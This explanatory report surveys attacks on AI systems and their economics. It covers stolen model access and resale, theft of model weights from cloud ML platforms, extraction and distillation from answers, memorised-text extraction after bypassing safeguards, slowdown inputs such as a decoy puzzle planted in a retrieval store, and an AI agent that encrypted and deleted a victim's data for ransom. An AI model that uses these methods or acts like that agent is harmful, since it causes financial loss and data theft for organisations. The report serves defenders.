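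Prices and limits now vary widely between models and contracts. Suppose the bank's contract allows 10 million tokens a minute on a model that costs an average of $15 per million. A thief who used the whole allowance would cost the bank $150 a minute, or $216,000 a day.

Real bills have gone higher. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills of up to $1 million* (2026) covers research by Google's threat intelligence group and Mandiant, its incident-response business. In one case, an attacker made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, costing the victim nearly $1 million. That is about $2 a call and a rate of about $3 million a day, around 65 times the rate in Brucato's worst case.

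A higher price per token probably doesn't explain most of the difference. Even at three times Claude 2's average price, $2,100 a minute would pay for roughly 44 million tokens, compared with 2 million in Brucato's example. The attacker probably had much higher limits, or a way around them. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* quotes Google on one such way, "burn and rotate", in which an attacker keeps creating and deleting short-lived service accounts.

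TechRadar also writes that costs can reach six figures in six minutes. That would require charges of almost $17,000 a minute, about eight times the rate in the million-dollar case. The Google wording that TechRadar and others quote supports only the weaker claim that costs can exceed $100,000 in a single day and rise sharply within hours.

Mining costs the victim much less per day than the million-dollar case did, in which the attacker spent about $8,200 every four minutes. The largest Ray cluster that Lumelsky and Elbaz describe had more than a thousand machines and would have cost about that much per day to rent, or over $3 million a year.

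### The resale market

According to Google's researchers, some groups break into companies while others run "LLM Mixers", services that pool stolen access and sell it. One of these, Jet Night, offers unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month, compared with $100 to $250 for a similar legitimate plan. Google thinks Jet Night can profit at that price only by using stolen keys. The attacker in the million-dollar case was supplying Jet Night.

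*Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, which Cohen and Fogel (2026) wrote for the company Pillar Security, describes another such business. Their honeypots recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day.

The operation had three stages. Automated scanners searched the internet for AI servers that didn't require a login. A second set of machines tested those servers to see which models they ran and how good the answers were. A marketplace called "The Unified LLM API Gateway" then sold access to models from more than 30 providers at 40–60% below the normal price. It advertised on Discord and Telegram and accepted PayPal.

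Cohen and Fogel traced the tests and the marketplace to the same operator, which is good evidence that the tests came from the marketplace. It is less clear who did the scanning. The tests usually came two to eight hours after public scans, so the marketplace may run its own scanners or may just read public scan results.

The 35,000 sessions were attacks on decoys, so they don't represent 35,000 victims, and not all of them came from people who wanted to resell model access. By late January, 60% of the attack traffic came from a separate campaign against servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to tools and databases. Cohen and Fogel think that campaign was looking for a way into companies' internal systems.

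The reseller's income is much harder to estimate than the victim's loss. If a reseller sold $1 million worth of tokens at 40–60% off, it would take in $400,000 to $600,000. But Jet Night charges a flat monthly fee, and it would need nearly 17,000 subscribers to collect $1 million in a month. Subscribers with an unlimited plan have no reason to limit their use, so they may cost the victim far more than they pay the reseller. Some of the income presumably goes to whoever stole the keys.

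The cost of renting a machine sets a rough upper limit on what a miner can earn from it. If mining regularly earned more, people would rent machines legally and mine on them until the profit disappeared. Lumelsky and Elbaz put the rental price of an A100, a graphics processor popular for AI work, at $3 to $4 an hour, so a miner who hijacks one should expect to earn less than $100 a day from it, and possibly far less.

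Mining has one big advantage over reselling access because the attacker doesn't need customers. A script can install the miner, and the pool pays out automatically. A reseller has to advertise, collect payments and keep the service running, which also gives investigators more evidence. Cohen and Fogel identified the operator of the marketplace they studied partly because its administration page displayed the operator's nickname.

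Google nevertheless expects criminals to prioritize LLMjacking over mining, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*. That's plausible for groups that already have a reseller to supply. Mining will probably remain simpler for attackers who break into random machines with automated scripts.

### Stolen models as attack tools

Some attackers keep the stolen access and use it to attack others. On 12 June 2026, Sysdig saw someone connect an automated hacking tool to an exposed server running Ollama, a program for self-hosting models that has no login by default. The tool used the server's model to identify software on a target, match it to known vulnerabilities, write test attacks and search captured files for passwords. The first session lasted about eight and a half hours, and the tool reconnected two days later.

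Clark, who analysed the case for Sysdig, notes that such a tool can make hundreds of model calls in a single attack. A commercial provider would charge for each call and might notice what the calls were for. An attacker can use an exposed Ollama server without a bill or a usage limit. Clark cites a count of roughly 175,000 such servers on the public internet, though this count, too, measures how many are exposed, not how many have been abused.

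The tool didn't attack any real organisation in the traffic that Sysdig saw. Every target was on a private network, and some were practice applications that the user had apparently built. Clark accepts that the tool might have a legitimate purpose, although using somebody else's server without permission was still theft. The case shows that stolen model access can help someone develop an attack tool, but not that it has already led to break-ins.

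The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has since linked resold access to real attacks. On 24 November 2026, it reported a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as attributing attackers' lower costs to hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Attackers are therefore among the resellers' customers, but the agency doesn't separate the effect of resellers from that of open models, which anyone can run legally on their own hardware.

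Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the company Infrawatch found such frameworks running on 8,105 machines. The frameworks began as legitimate security testing tools, so some of the machines may belong to professional testers.

### Running up a bill to cause harm

An attacker can carry out a denial-of-wallet attack without breaking in. Anyone can send messages to the bank's public chatbot, and each one costs the bank money. The application adds its standing instructions and the retrieved documents to every question, so the bank pays for many more tokens than the customer typed. If an average exchange costs 3 cents and an attacker's script sends 200 questions a minute, the bank loses $6 a minute, or $8,640 a day.

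A stolen provider key makes the attack more powerful because the attacker can bypass any limits the bank built into the chatbot. The attacker can then choose the most expensive model on the account and ask for the longest possible answers.

The bank can protect itself with a spending cap, but the chatbot stops working when spending reaches the cap. Usage limits create a similar problem because, as Brucato notes, an attacker who uses up the victim's quota can block the victim from using its own models. An attacker who wants to hurt the bank may be as happy with blocking its access as with running up a large bill.

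The evidence for denial of wallet as a motive is weaker than for the other two. The attackers whom Sysdig, Google and Pillar Security describe mostly used the stolen access or sold it, and the victim's loss was a side effect. The bill doesn't show the attacker's motive, since $100,000 of usage costs the victim the same whether the attacker reads the answers or throws them away. To establish the motive, investigators would need to see the requests or find out who received the answers.

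### Why an attacker who wants money may stay hidden

An attacker's total income from stolen access depends on how long the access lasts as well as how fast they use it, so even an attacker who wants money quickly may not earn the most by using as much as possible before the victim notices.

IronErn440's 60% limit sacrifices 40% of the possible hourly income, but it earns more overall if the miner survives more than 1.67 times as long as it would at full speed. If the owner would notice a full-speed miner after three days, the slower one has to last more than five days. Some machines in the first ShadowRay campaign stayed compromised for about seven months, so this is easy to achieve. An attacker who needs months of access for mining has a strategic objective, even though the only motive is money.

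With LLMjacking, the choice between slow and fast theft is less clear. A thief who uses $200 a day of the bank's model access, little enough to look like normal variation, takes $18,000 over 90 days. A thief who uses $100 a minute takes the same amount in three hours, and doesn't have to worry that the bank will replace the key next month or that another criminal will find it and use it up.

Using stolen keys quickly makes the most sense when they are easy to replace. A group with thousands of keys, which the March 2026 compromise of LiteLLM could have supplied, loses little when a victim cancels one. A reseller has more reason to be careful because its customers expect the service to work. Jet Night has announced several outages, which Google attributes to victims finding the break-ins and cancelling their keys.

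In ITWeb's *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security*, Allan Juma of the security company ESET says that cloud platforms can warn customers about unusual spending, but only if the customer has set up alerts. Without them, the victim may not notice the theft until the next bill. Juma also recommends watching for logins from places where the company has no staff, which can reveal a thief who spends too little to trigger an alert.

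Attackers seem to know this. One group in Google's research tested stolen keys with requests too small to trigger the victim's alerts, and another attacker kept checking the victim's billing page to see how much the attack was costing. Others created extra accounts, including one disguised as an internal tool for reducing bills, so they could return. Such access is useful for more than running models, and in one of the intrusions the attacker searched the victim's data tables for passwords and sensitive information.

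## Stealing models and data

An intruder who searches a bank's data tables may find customer records or a fraud model, which may be worth more than computing power. The bank can't cancel stolen copies of these as it could a stolen key. It may never notice the theft, because the originals stay in place and keep working.

### What a thief might copy

A competitor who copies a trained model's parameters (weights) can run the model without paying for its training, or train it further for another purpose. Hawkins and Thompson give the example of a model that predicts commodity prices, which a thief could use to trade. Hawkins adds that someone could study a model to learn how its owner's business works, or plant hidden behaviour in a copy and pass that copy on to other users.

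A stolen model's value depends on who gets it. A bank's fraud model is tailored to its own customers, so a rival bank may gain little from it, but a gang with stolen cards could use a copy to practise evading detection.

Training data often keeps its value longer than the model trained on it. A thief with the bank's payment records can train a model this year and a better one next year. Identity thieves would also want these records, and a foreign intelligence service could use them to see where particular people travel and what they buy. Training data can also help with the next attack. Hawkins and Thompson point out that the data used to train a coding assistant may include passwords, and that any training set helps an attacker understand how the model learns.

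The documents in the chatbot's vector store are useful to people who know nothing about machine learning. An internal guide might explain how staff verify a caller's identity, or which refunds need a second signature. A fraudster could use this information the same day, and an extortionist could threaten to publish it.

Prompts are probably worth the least, since a rival could write similar ones. They do help someone who plans to manipulate the chatbot, because they show what it must refuse and which tools it can use. Logs are more sensitive because customers describe their money problems in them, and they can also be sold. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers buy logs of other people's conversations with American models to train their own models. The bank's AI gateway logs contain conversations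 of this kind.

### Three routes to a model's abilities

Someone who wants a model's capabilities can copy its files, reconstruct its parameters from its answers (extraction), or train another model on those answers (distillation). Hawkins and Thompson also use "model extraction" for copying files, but here the term means only reconstruction.

| Route | Access needed | Cost to the attacker | Fidelity | Chance of detection |
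|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the files | An account that can read the registry or the storage behind it | Little once inside, though a large model needs expensive hardware to run | Exact | Low unless the owner logs downloads and checks the logs |
| Extraction | Permission to send queries, preferably to a service that returns numerical scores | A few queries for a small linear model, but impractical for a whole large language model | Exact for simple models, partial or approximate for complex ones | Low for a few queries, higher as the number grows |
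| Distillation | Permission to send queries, often through many accounts | Up to millions of queries, plus the hardware to train the new model | Similar answers on the chosen tasks, with different parameters | High for large campaigns, but perhaps only after the attacker has collected plenty of answers |

### Copying the files

X-Force Red has shown how to copy models from four platforms with stolen credentials. Hawkins and Thompson describe the attacks on Azure Machine Learning and Google's Vertex AI, and Hawkins describes those on MLflow and SageMaker. The Azure Machine Learning attack required only a login that a phished data scientist had authorised, and the MLflow attack required only a password from a notebook.

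An attacker can reach Vertex AI much as they would MLflow, by using phishing to get into an employee's workstation. Here the workstation belongs to a machine-learning engineer and holds access tokens for Google Cloud. The attacker can use one of these tokens to list the models in a project, export one to a storage area that the engineer's account can reach, and download it. The export creates an extra copy, which defenders may notice.

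The SageMaker attack starts with Amazon keys that an organisation has left in a public GitLab account. The attacker needs read-only access, which two of Amazon's ready-made permission sets provide. One lets the attacker list the models in the registry, and the other lets the attacker download the model files from S3.

Read-only access is enough to steal a model, because anyone who can read the file can copy it. Companies tend to think of this access as safe and give it to auditors, dashboards and new employees because it can't break anything. Amazon's general read-only permission for S3 covers all the storage in an account, so a company can reduce the risk by limiting each user to the storage areas they need.

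Hawkins also suggests ways to catch the theft. One rule for SageMaker flags a user who lists the models, looks up the details of one and downloads files, all from the same address within 24 hours. A thief could avoid detection by spreading these steps over several days, and the rule could also flag data scientists doing their normal work. On MLflow, the operator has to turn on extra logging to get a proper record of downloads.

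Size gives some protection to the largest models because they take longer to copy. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the Chinese news report *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026). At one byte per parameter, copying a model that size over a connection of one gigabit per second would take more than six hours, while copying the bank's fraud model might take a few seconds.

### Reconstructing a model from its answers

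Suppose the bank's fraud model were very simple and used only two facts about a payment:

score = b + w₁ × amount + w₂ × recent payments

The amount is in hundreds of dollars, and "recent payments" is the number of times someone has used the card in the past hour. The attacker knows what the inputs are, but not the three parameters b, w₁ and w₂.

The attacker asks for the score of a payment with zero for both inputs and gets 2, so b is 2. An amount of 1 with no recent payments scores 5, so w₁ is 3. An amount of 0 with one recent payment scores 7, so w₂ is 5. The attacker can now calculate the score of any payment without asking the bank. A $400 payment on a card with two recent payments, for example, scores 2 + 12 + 10 = 24.

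A real service might reject a payment of zero, but any three payments work as long as they give three independent equations. A linear model with 200 inputs has 201 unknown parameters, so an attacker needs 201 well-chosen queries to recover them.

Hiding the score makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. If the bank only approves or declines, the attacker can vary the amount until the answer changes. At that point the score equals the bank's threshold, which gives one equation. The attacker can locate the point to within a thousandth of the original range in about ten queries by halving the range each time. Enough of these points reveal the parameters up to a common scale, which is all the attacker needs to copy every decision. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, an academic paper cited by Hawkins and Thompson, describes extracting models from BigML through queries alone.

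A large language model has far too many unknowns for this method. Even if every query gave one usable equation, collecting 2.8 trillion of them at a thousand queries a second would take almost 90 years. The equations would also be much harder to solve, because the model has many layers with non-linear steps between them, so each parameter's effect depends on the others. And a chatbot usually returns text, which reveals much less than exact scores.

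Attackers may still be able to steal part of a language model by querying it. The final layer is usually linear and turns the model's internal state into a score for every possible next token. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this linear structure to recover the final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20 in queries. Their method relied on score information that the service returned at the time, and it didn't recover the layers underneath.

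### Training another model on the answers

A developer who can't recover a model's parameters may settle for another model that gives similar answers. In distillation, the developer sends a strong model many prompts, collects its answers and trains another model to imitate them. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

The largest reported campaigns used AI companies' public services rather than breaking into an MLOps platform. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

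The number of exchanges doesn't measure how useful they were. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. A model trained on these responses can learn the method as well as the answer. Other prompts had Claude grade work against a set of criteria, and DeepSeek could use the grades to guide its own model's training. Moonshot and MiniMax concentrated on coding and the use of software tools.

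Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers. Anthropic says one reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation prompts with requests from its other customers. This resembles the resale market for stolen keys, but Anthropic doesn't mention keys stolen from Claude customers.

Distillation on this scale is affordable for a company. If the average exchange used 4,000 tokens at $15 per million, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would have cost about $780,000. MiniMax would also have had to pay to train its own model, and Anthropic notes that distillation at scale requires advanced chips.

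Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with high confidence, using IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers. The post doesn't include the underlying records, so outsiders can't check these findings. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the matter.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Anthropic's post includes no reply from the three companies. In July Moonshot denied a separate rumour that it had distilled its new Kimi K3 model from an existing one. Huang Zhenxin, its head of enterprise business, told reporters that K3 improved mainly through original changes to its architecture. That could be true even if Moonshot had also trained K3 on some of Claude's answers. 李 reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI, who criticised K3's release, conceded that distillation couldn't account for the model's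 performance.

Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers thought the claims about K3 lacked evidence. A few days later, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce (2026), in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, dismissed the American accusations as baseless. The ministry added that many US companies had distilled Chinese models, so its position is partly a denial and partly a defence of the practice.

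The NSA, CISA and FBI made more specific accusations in September. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six developers and alleges that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' development and think it saves them a lot of time and money.

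Some of the dates in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025, and DeepSeek had released R1 early that year. The list may include models used for later versions of V3, but DeepSeek can't have used all of them to make R1.

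China's commerce ministry called these claims groundless too and promised countermeasures if the US acted on them, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). The American companies are also open to a charge of hypocrisy. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that many people accuse them of training their own models on other people's work without permission.

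OpenAI then accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation on 30 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* reports that on 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw up to 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users that used a particular technique to expose the model's hidden reasoning. OpenAI wasn't sure that everyone involved belonged to one group, but linked a core of them to Moonshot. It confirmed that Moonshot hadn't hacked its systems or accessed stored chats.

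Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, so the requests at that peak came too late to help train it. OpenAI says the campaign began on 1 July, so only about two weeks of requests before the release could have contributed. The campaign is better evidence of an attempt to distil OpenAI's models than of how Moonshot built K3.

Providers look for accounts that run day and night, or new subscriptions that reach their limits almost at once. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists these signs and some countermeasures, such as quietly sending suspected distillers to a weaker model. How often distillation goes unnoticed is unknown, because the known campaigns are the ones that providers caught. Distillation from purchased logs is especially hard to detect because the original conversations were legitimate.

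### Getting training data out of a model

A model's answers can also reveal some of its training data. A language model learns to predict the next token in its training texts, and it may memorise a passage that appears in them many times. An attacker who supplies the opening words of a memorised passage can sometimes get the model to produce the rest.

To recall a passage exactly, the model must assign a very high probability to each correct token. At 90% per token, it will reproduce a 50-token passage about once in 200 attempts, because 0.9⁵⁰ is about 0.005. At 99%, it will succeed about six times in ten.

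In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a book commercial chatbots would reproduce. They gave each model the beginning of a book and then repeatedly asked it to continue. After they bypassed its safeguards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word. GPT-4.1 produced 4% before it refused to continue.

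A famous book is easy for a model to memorise because copies and quotations appear all over the internet. A model is much less likely to memorise a customer record that appears only once in its training data. The bank's chatbot also runs on other companies' models and looks up the bank's documents as needed, so the models' parameters shouldn't contain those documents. If the bank trained a model further on old customer chats, that model's parameters could contain customer data.

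The fraud model returns only a score, so it can't output anyone's payment history. But it may score payments from its training data more confidently than new ones, and an attacker could use the difference to guess whether a particular payment was in the data. A stolen copy of the model makes this easier to test. An intruder who can open the training data doesn't need to guess, so memorisation matters most when the attacker has only the model.

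### Convictions, confirmed breaches and claims

In the best-known criminal case, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets about how to train models. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that a judge threw out part of the conviction in August. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding knew the theft would benefit the Chinese government.

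The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The files described Google's AI chips and the systems that link thousands of them for training. The case therefore proves that somebody stole secrets useful for building models, but it didn't involve stolen weights or training data.

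Ding seems to have wanted to compete. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document from Ding's own company in China as saying of Google's computing platform, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

The AI company Fireworks has confirmed that intruders stole data in October 2026. The intruders reached its development machines through a cloud provider that hosted them, then ran a program there that exposed more customer data. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that they accessed datasets, other AI-related data and invoices. Fireworks attributes an earlier breach that month to a well-known criminal group that wants money. It hasn't said that anyone took model weights.

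Another confirmed breach affected Mercor, which supplies training data to several leading AI companies. Mercor traced it to the March compromise of LiteLLM. The extortion group Lapsus$ claims to have taken up to four terabytes of data, but Biometric Update's *AI company’s breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier* reports that Mercor hasn't confirmed how much data the group has or whether it is authentic.

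Clubic's *Les secrets les mieux gardés de l'IA menacés après une fuite* reports that Lapsus$ offered 939 gigabytes of source code, 211 gigabytes of user data and about three terabytes of interview videos for sale. Clubic argues that AI companies worry less about the personal data than about their methods, such as how they select examples and instruct people to label them. Several competing companies used Mercor, so one breach there could expose methods from all of them. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* reports that Meta paused its work with Mercor while it investigated.

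ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, also exposed internal datasets. None of these cases involved a confirmed theft of a leading AI company's model weights.

### How extortion turns data into money

In ordinary ransomware attacks, criminals encrypt the victim's files and demand payment for the key. A victim with good backups can restore the files and refuse to pay. But backups don't help when a thief has copied the files and threatens to publish them.

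A thief with the bank's payment records doesn't need to find a buyer either, since the bank has a strong reason to pay to keep them private. The thief can also threaten to publish the fraud model, which would let any card thief test payments against it.

An extortionist has to convince the victim that the data is real, which is one reason to release samples. Lapsus$ posted internal messages and videos that it said came from Mercor. Paying doesn't end the victim's risk, because the victim can't verify that the extortionist has deleted every copy. The extortionist can still demand more money or sell the data.

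### When one theft is enough

An extortionist needs to steal the data only once. So does an identity thief, since customers' names and dates of birth hardly change. Losing access the next day matters little to either of them.

A stolen model loses value as its owner replaces the original. The bank retrains its fraud model every week, so a gang that tests payments against a six-month-old copy may get misleading results. The gang would do better with an account that can still read the registry. Distillers have a similar problem when a provider releases a better model. When Anthropic released one during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

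Stealing live data requires the longest access. Hawkins notes that an attacker who controls the server running a model can intercept what users send and what the model returns. An intelligence service that controlled a bank's server in this way could follow one customer's payments as they happen, but only until the bank removed its access.

Every return also gives the victim another chance to catch the thief. If each visit carries an independent 2% risk of discovery, a thief who copies the fraud model every week has a 35% chance of going unnoticed for a year. Visiting four times a year would raise that chance to 92%, but the thief's copy would sometimes be almost three months old.

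## Stopping or degrading the service

An attacker with an availability objective wants to stop or degrade the bank's fraud detection. The attacker can flood the model with requests, send inputs that take unusually long to process, overwhelm the bank's investigators with false alarms, or destroy the models, data and training runs. By contrast, a thief who copies the fraud model wants it to keep running normally, because an outage would bring engineers to the machine.

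### Flooding a model with requests

The bank handles a million card payments a day, or about 12 a second on average. Suppose its scoring server can handle 200 a second, which leaves plenty of spare capacity for busy afternoons. If an attacker sends 1,000 requests a second and the server treats all requests alike, only about one payment in five gets a score.

The scoring server accepts requests only from the bank's own systems, so this attacker needs access to the bank's network or a stolen login to the platform. The public chatbot is easier to flood with requests.

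What the attacker gains depends on what the payment system does when no score arrives. If it declines the payment, customers can't buy anything, which suits an extortionist. If it approves the payment, sales continue, but a gang with stolen cards can spend without any check. A cautious bank would fall back on simple rules, such as approving only small payments, and the gang would then gain much less.

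Engineers can usually spot a flood quickly from the jump in requests and block the senders. They can also rent more servers until it passes, but if the rental cost is the harm, the attacker has achieved denial of wallet instead.

### Inputs that take unusually long

An attacker can send far fewer requests if each one takes the model longer to process. This hardly works against the fraud model, which uses about the same amount of computation for every payment. A language model uses more computation as it reads and writes more tokens, so some inputs require much more than others.

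Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues studied inputs that increase a model's running time or energy use in *Sponge Examples* (2021). One of their methods started with random inputs, measured the time or energy each used, then combined and altered those that used the most and repeated the process. Strange text can take more computation because it contains few familiar words, so the model splits it into many short tokens. Some hardware also saves energy by skipping multiplications by zero, and inputs that leave fewer zeros inside the model reduce that saving.

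The attack often made language models use 30 times as much time and energy. Against Microsoft's Azure translation service, it raised the response time from one millisecond to six seconds, a factor of 6,000. The effect on image models was much smaller. The researchers proposed cutting off any request that uses far more energy than normal.

A cut-off is harder to set for a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers, because some legitimate questions need a lot of it. In *OverThink* (2025), Kumar, Roh and colleagues exploited this by hiding a decoy puzzle in text that the model would retrieve while answering somebody else's question. The model worked through the puzzle and could still answer the user correctly, but with a slowdown of up to 18 times on one set of questions and 46 times on another.

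With this method, the attacker doesn't have to send the model any requests. If they plant a puzzle in a document in the bank's vector store, every customer whose question retrieves that document triggers the extra work. The bank can't block the senders because they are its own customers.

### How a few slow requests fill a server

Suppose the bank moves its chatbot to a language model on its own machines, which can answer ten questions at a time. The number of places in use is then, on average:

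places in use = requests per second × seconds per request

Customers ask one question a second and each answer takes five seconds, so their questions fill five of the ten places. An attacker would have to send 60 ordinary questions a minute to fill the other five, which would double the traffic.

If each of the attacker's requests takes 150 seconds, 30 times as long as a normal one, two a minute are enough to fill the service, though they make up only about 3% of all requests. At three a minute, the requests need 12.5 places, more than the service has, and the queue grows for as long as the attack continues. Each minute of the attack then adds about 15 seconds to a new customer's wait, which reaches two and a half minutes after ten minutes.

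These numbers are rough, because real servers process requests in batches and slow down before they are full. Even so, a limit on the number of messages may not help, since no reasonable limit would stop someone who sends three a minute. Limiting the processing time works better. If the bank stops every answer after 25 seconds, the attacker needs 12 questions a minute to fill the five spare places. But the same limit would leave customers without an answer if their questions had retrieved a planted puzzle.

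If an outside provider runs the model, the attacker is unlikely to overload the provider's machines and would instead exhaust the bank's usage limit.

### Burying investigators in false alarms

The chaff Patel and colleagues describe leaves the model running at full speed but makes its output useless to the people who have to act on it. Attackers used this idea before MLOps platforms existed. In 2001, for example, a tool called Stick could flood network intrusion detectors with false alarms.

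Of the bank's million payments a day, 1,000 are fraudulent. If the model flags 0.1% of the legitimate ones, investigators get about 1,000 false alarms a day. If that rate rises to 1%, they get about 10,000.

Suppose the model also catches 800 of the 1,000 frauds. About 44% of its alarms are real at the lower rate, but only 7% at the higher rate. The model still catches as much fraud as before, but an investigator will now find, on average, only one real fraud in every 14 cases they open.

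At five minutes per alarm, the original workload takes 19 investigators working eight-hour days. The new one would take about 112. If the bank still has only 19 investigators and they pick alarms at random, they will check about 17% of the alarms and find roughly 135 frauds a day instead of 800. They could start with the highest-scoring alarms, but this won't help much if the chaff scores highly too.

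An outsider would find it hard to cause this many false alarms. Adding 9,000 a day means making thousands of payments that look fraudulent, probably with hundreds of cards, and the bank might notice the pattern. An intruder on the platform could cause them by lowering the score at which the model raises an alarm, which may be a single setting. The intruder could also corrupt one of the model's inputs, for example by marking every payment as foreign.

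The bank can respond by raising the score needed for an alarm, but then more real fraud gets through. It can also switch the model off and go back to checking payments by hand. The same 19 investigators could check about 1,800 payments a day, and would find about two frauds if they chose payments at random. Simple rules would help them find more, but a fraud gang would still gain a great deal from the model being switched off.

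### Ransomware aimed at AI files

Destroying a model takes more access than slowing it down. In July 2026 Sysdig reported two attacks that an operator it calls JADEPUFFER carried out with an AI agent. Both times, the operator got in through the same server, which ran Langflow, a tool for building applications on language models, by exploiting a flaw that let outsiders run code without logging in.

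In the first attack, the agent searched the Langflow server for passwords and keys, then used the server to attack a separate production database. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) reports that the agent encrypted 1,342 configuration items, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. The agent then deleted whole databases. It had generated a random encryption key and displayed it once without saving it, so the victim couldn't have recovered the data even by paying.

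Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, quotes Aaron Walton of the security company Expel, who thinks the human behind the agent was an amateur. Losing the key supports this view. Walton also says the operator gave no Bitcoin address, but Clark found one in the note. The address is a well-known example from Bitcoin's documentation, so the agent may have repeated it from its training data. It also belongs to a real wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin, and Clark couldn't tell whether the operator controls that wallet.

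This attack came in through an AI tool, but the only data it is known to have destroyed was ordinary business data. The second attack was aimed at AI. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) describes a new program, ENCFORGE, that encrypts about 180 types of file, including model weights, training datasets and the indexes of vector stores. Its help text gives two kinds of model file as examples of types an operator might add. When the first attempt to download ENCFORGE failed, the agent wrote and corrected scripts to get around the problem in less than five and a half minutes.

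The ENCFORGE case is good evidence that someone has built ransomware for AI files, but much weaker evidence that any organisation has lost a model to it. The Hacker News' *New ENCFORGE Ransomware Targets AI Model Files in Langflow RCE Attack* (2026) notes that Sysdig disclosed a single session and named no victim. The Langflow server may also have been a honeypot. Clark's account of the first attack mentions text planted for the agent to read and a stolen file that stayed "inside the jail", though Clark never calls the server a decoy.

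Clark estimates that replacing a fine-tuned company model costs $75,000 to $500,000 in computing and engineers' time. Victims can restore an encrypted model if they have a backup, although Clark writes that encrypted models can't be restored. A bank that keeps last week's fraud model on separate storage loses a week of changes. If a bank kept the model and its training data on the same machine and has no copy of either, it has to rebuild the data before it can retrain the model.

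A victim would sensibly pay no more than these costs plus the business it loses while the model is down. The costs are in the same range as ordinary ransoms. Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026) gives a recent median payment of $400,000 and an average of just over $1 million. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, estimates that only 28% of victims paid in 2025. ENCFORGE can't copy files to the attacker, so its operator has no stolen data to use as a threat.

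### The reported Qilin link

Some reports say that Qilin, a ransomware group that claimed more than 1,000 victims in 2025, exploited a flaw in the AI gateway LiteLLM known as CVE-2026-42271. The flaw let anyone with a low-privilege key to a gateway run commands on its server. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* explains that researchers could combine it with a second flaw to get in without a key.

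CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 8 June 2026, so somebody almost certainly exploited it. CybelAngel's *Top 7 Things to Know About the LiteLLM CVE-2026-42271 Exploit* claims that the listing ties the flaw to the ransomware group Qilin. But two copies of the listing, CIRCL's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026) and TACERT's *【Vulnerability Alert】CISA Added 7 Known Exploited Vulnerabilities to the KEV Catalog* (2026), give its ransomware use as "Unknown". SOCRadar's *CVE-2026-42271* still had the same entry in mid-September and points out that "Unknown" means CISA has recorded no ransomware use, which doesn't rule it out.

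The most likely explanation is that CybelAngel attached Qilin to the wrong flaw, because it mentions attacks on Check Point's VPN software in the same passage as its claim about LiteLLM. CISA listed the LiteLLM flaw and a Check Point VPN flaw at the same time, as Paganini (2026) reported in *U.S. CISA adds BerriAI LiteLLM and Check Point Security Gateway flaws*. TACERT's notice marks the Check Point flaw as "Known" for ransomware. According to Rapid7, Check Point has linked at least one attack on its VPN software to a Qilin affiliate, with medium confidence.

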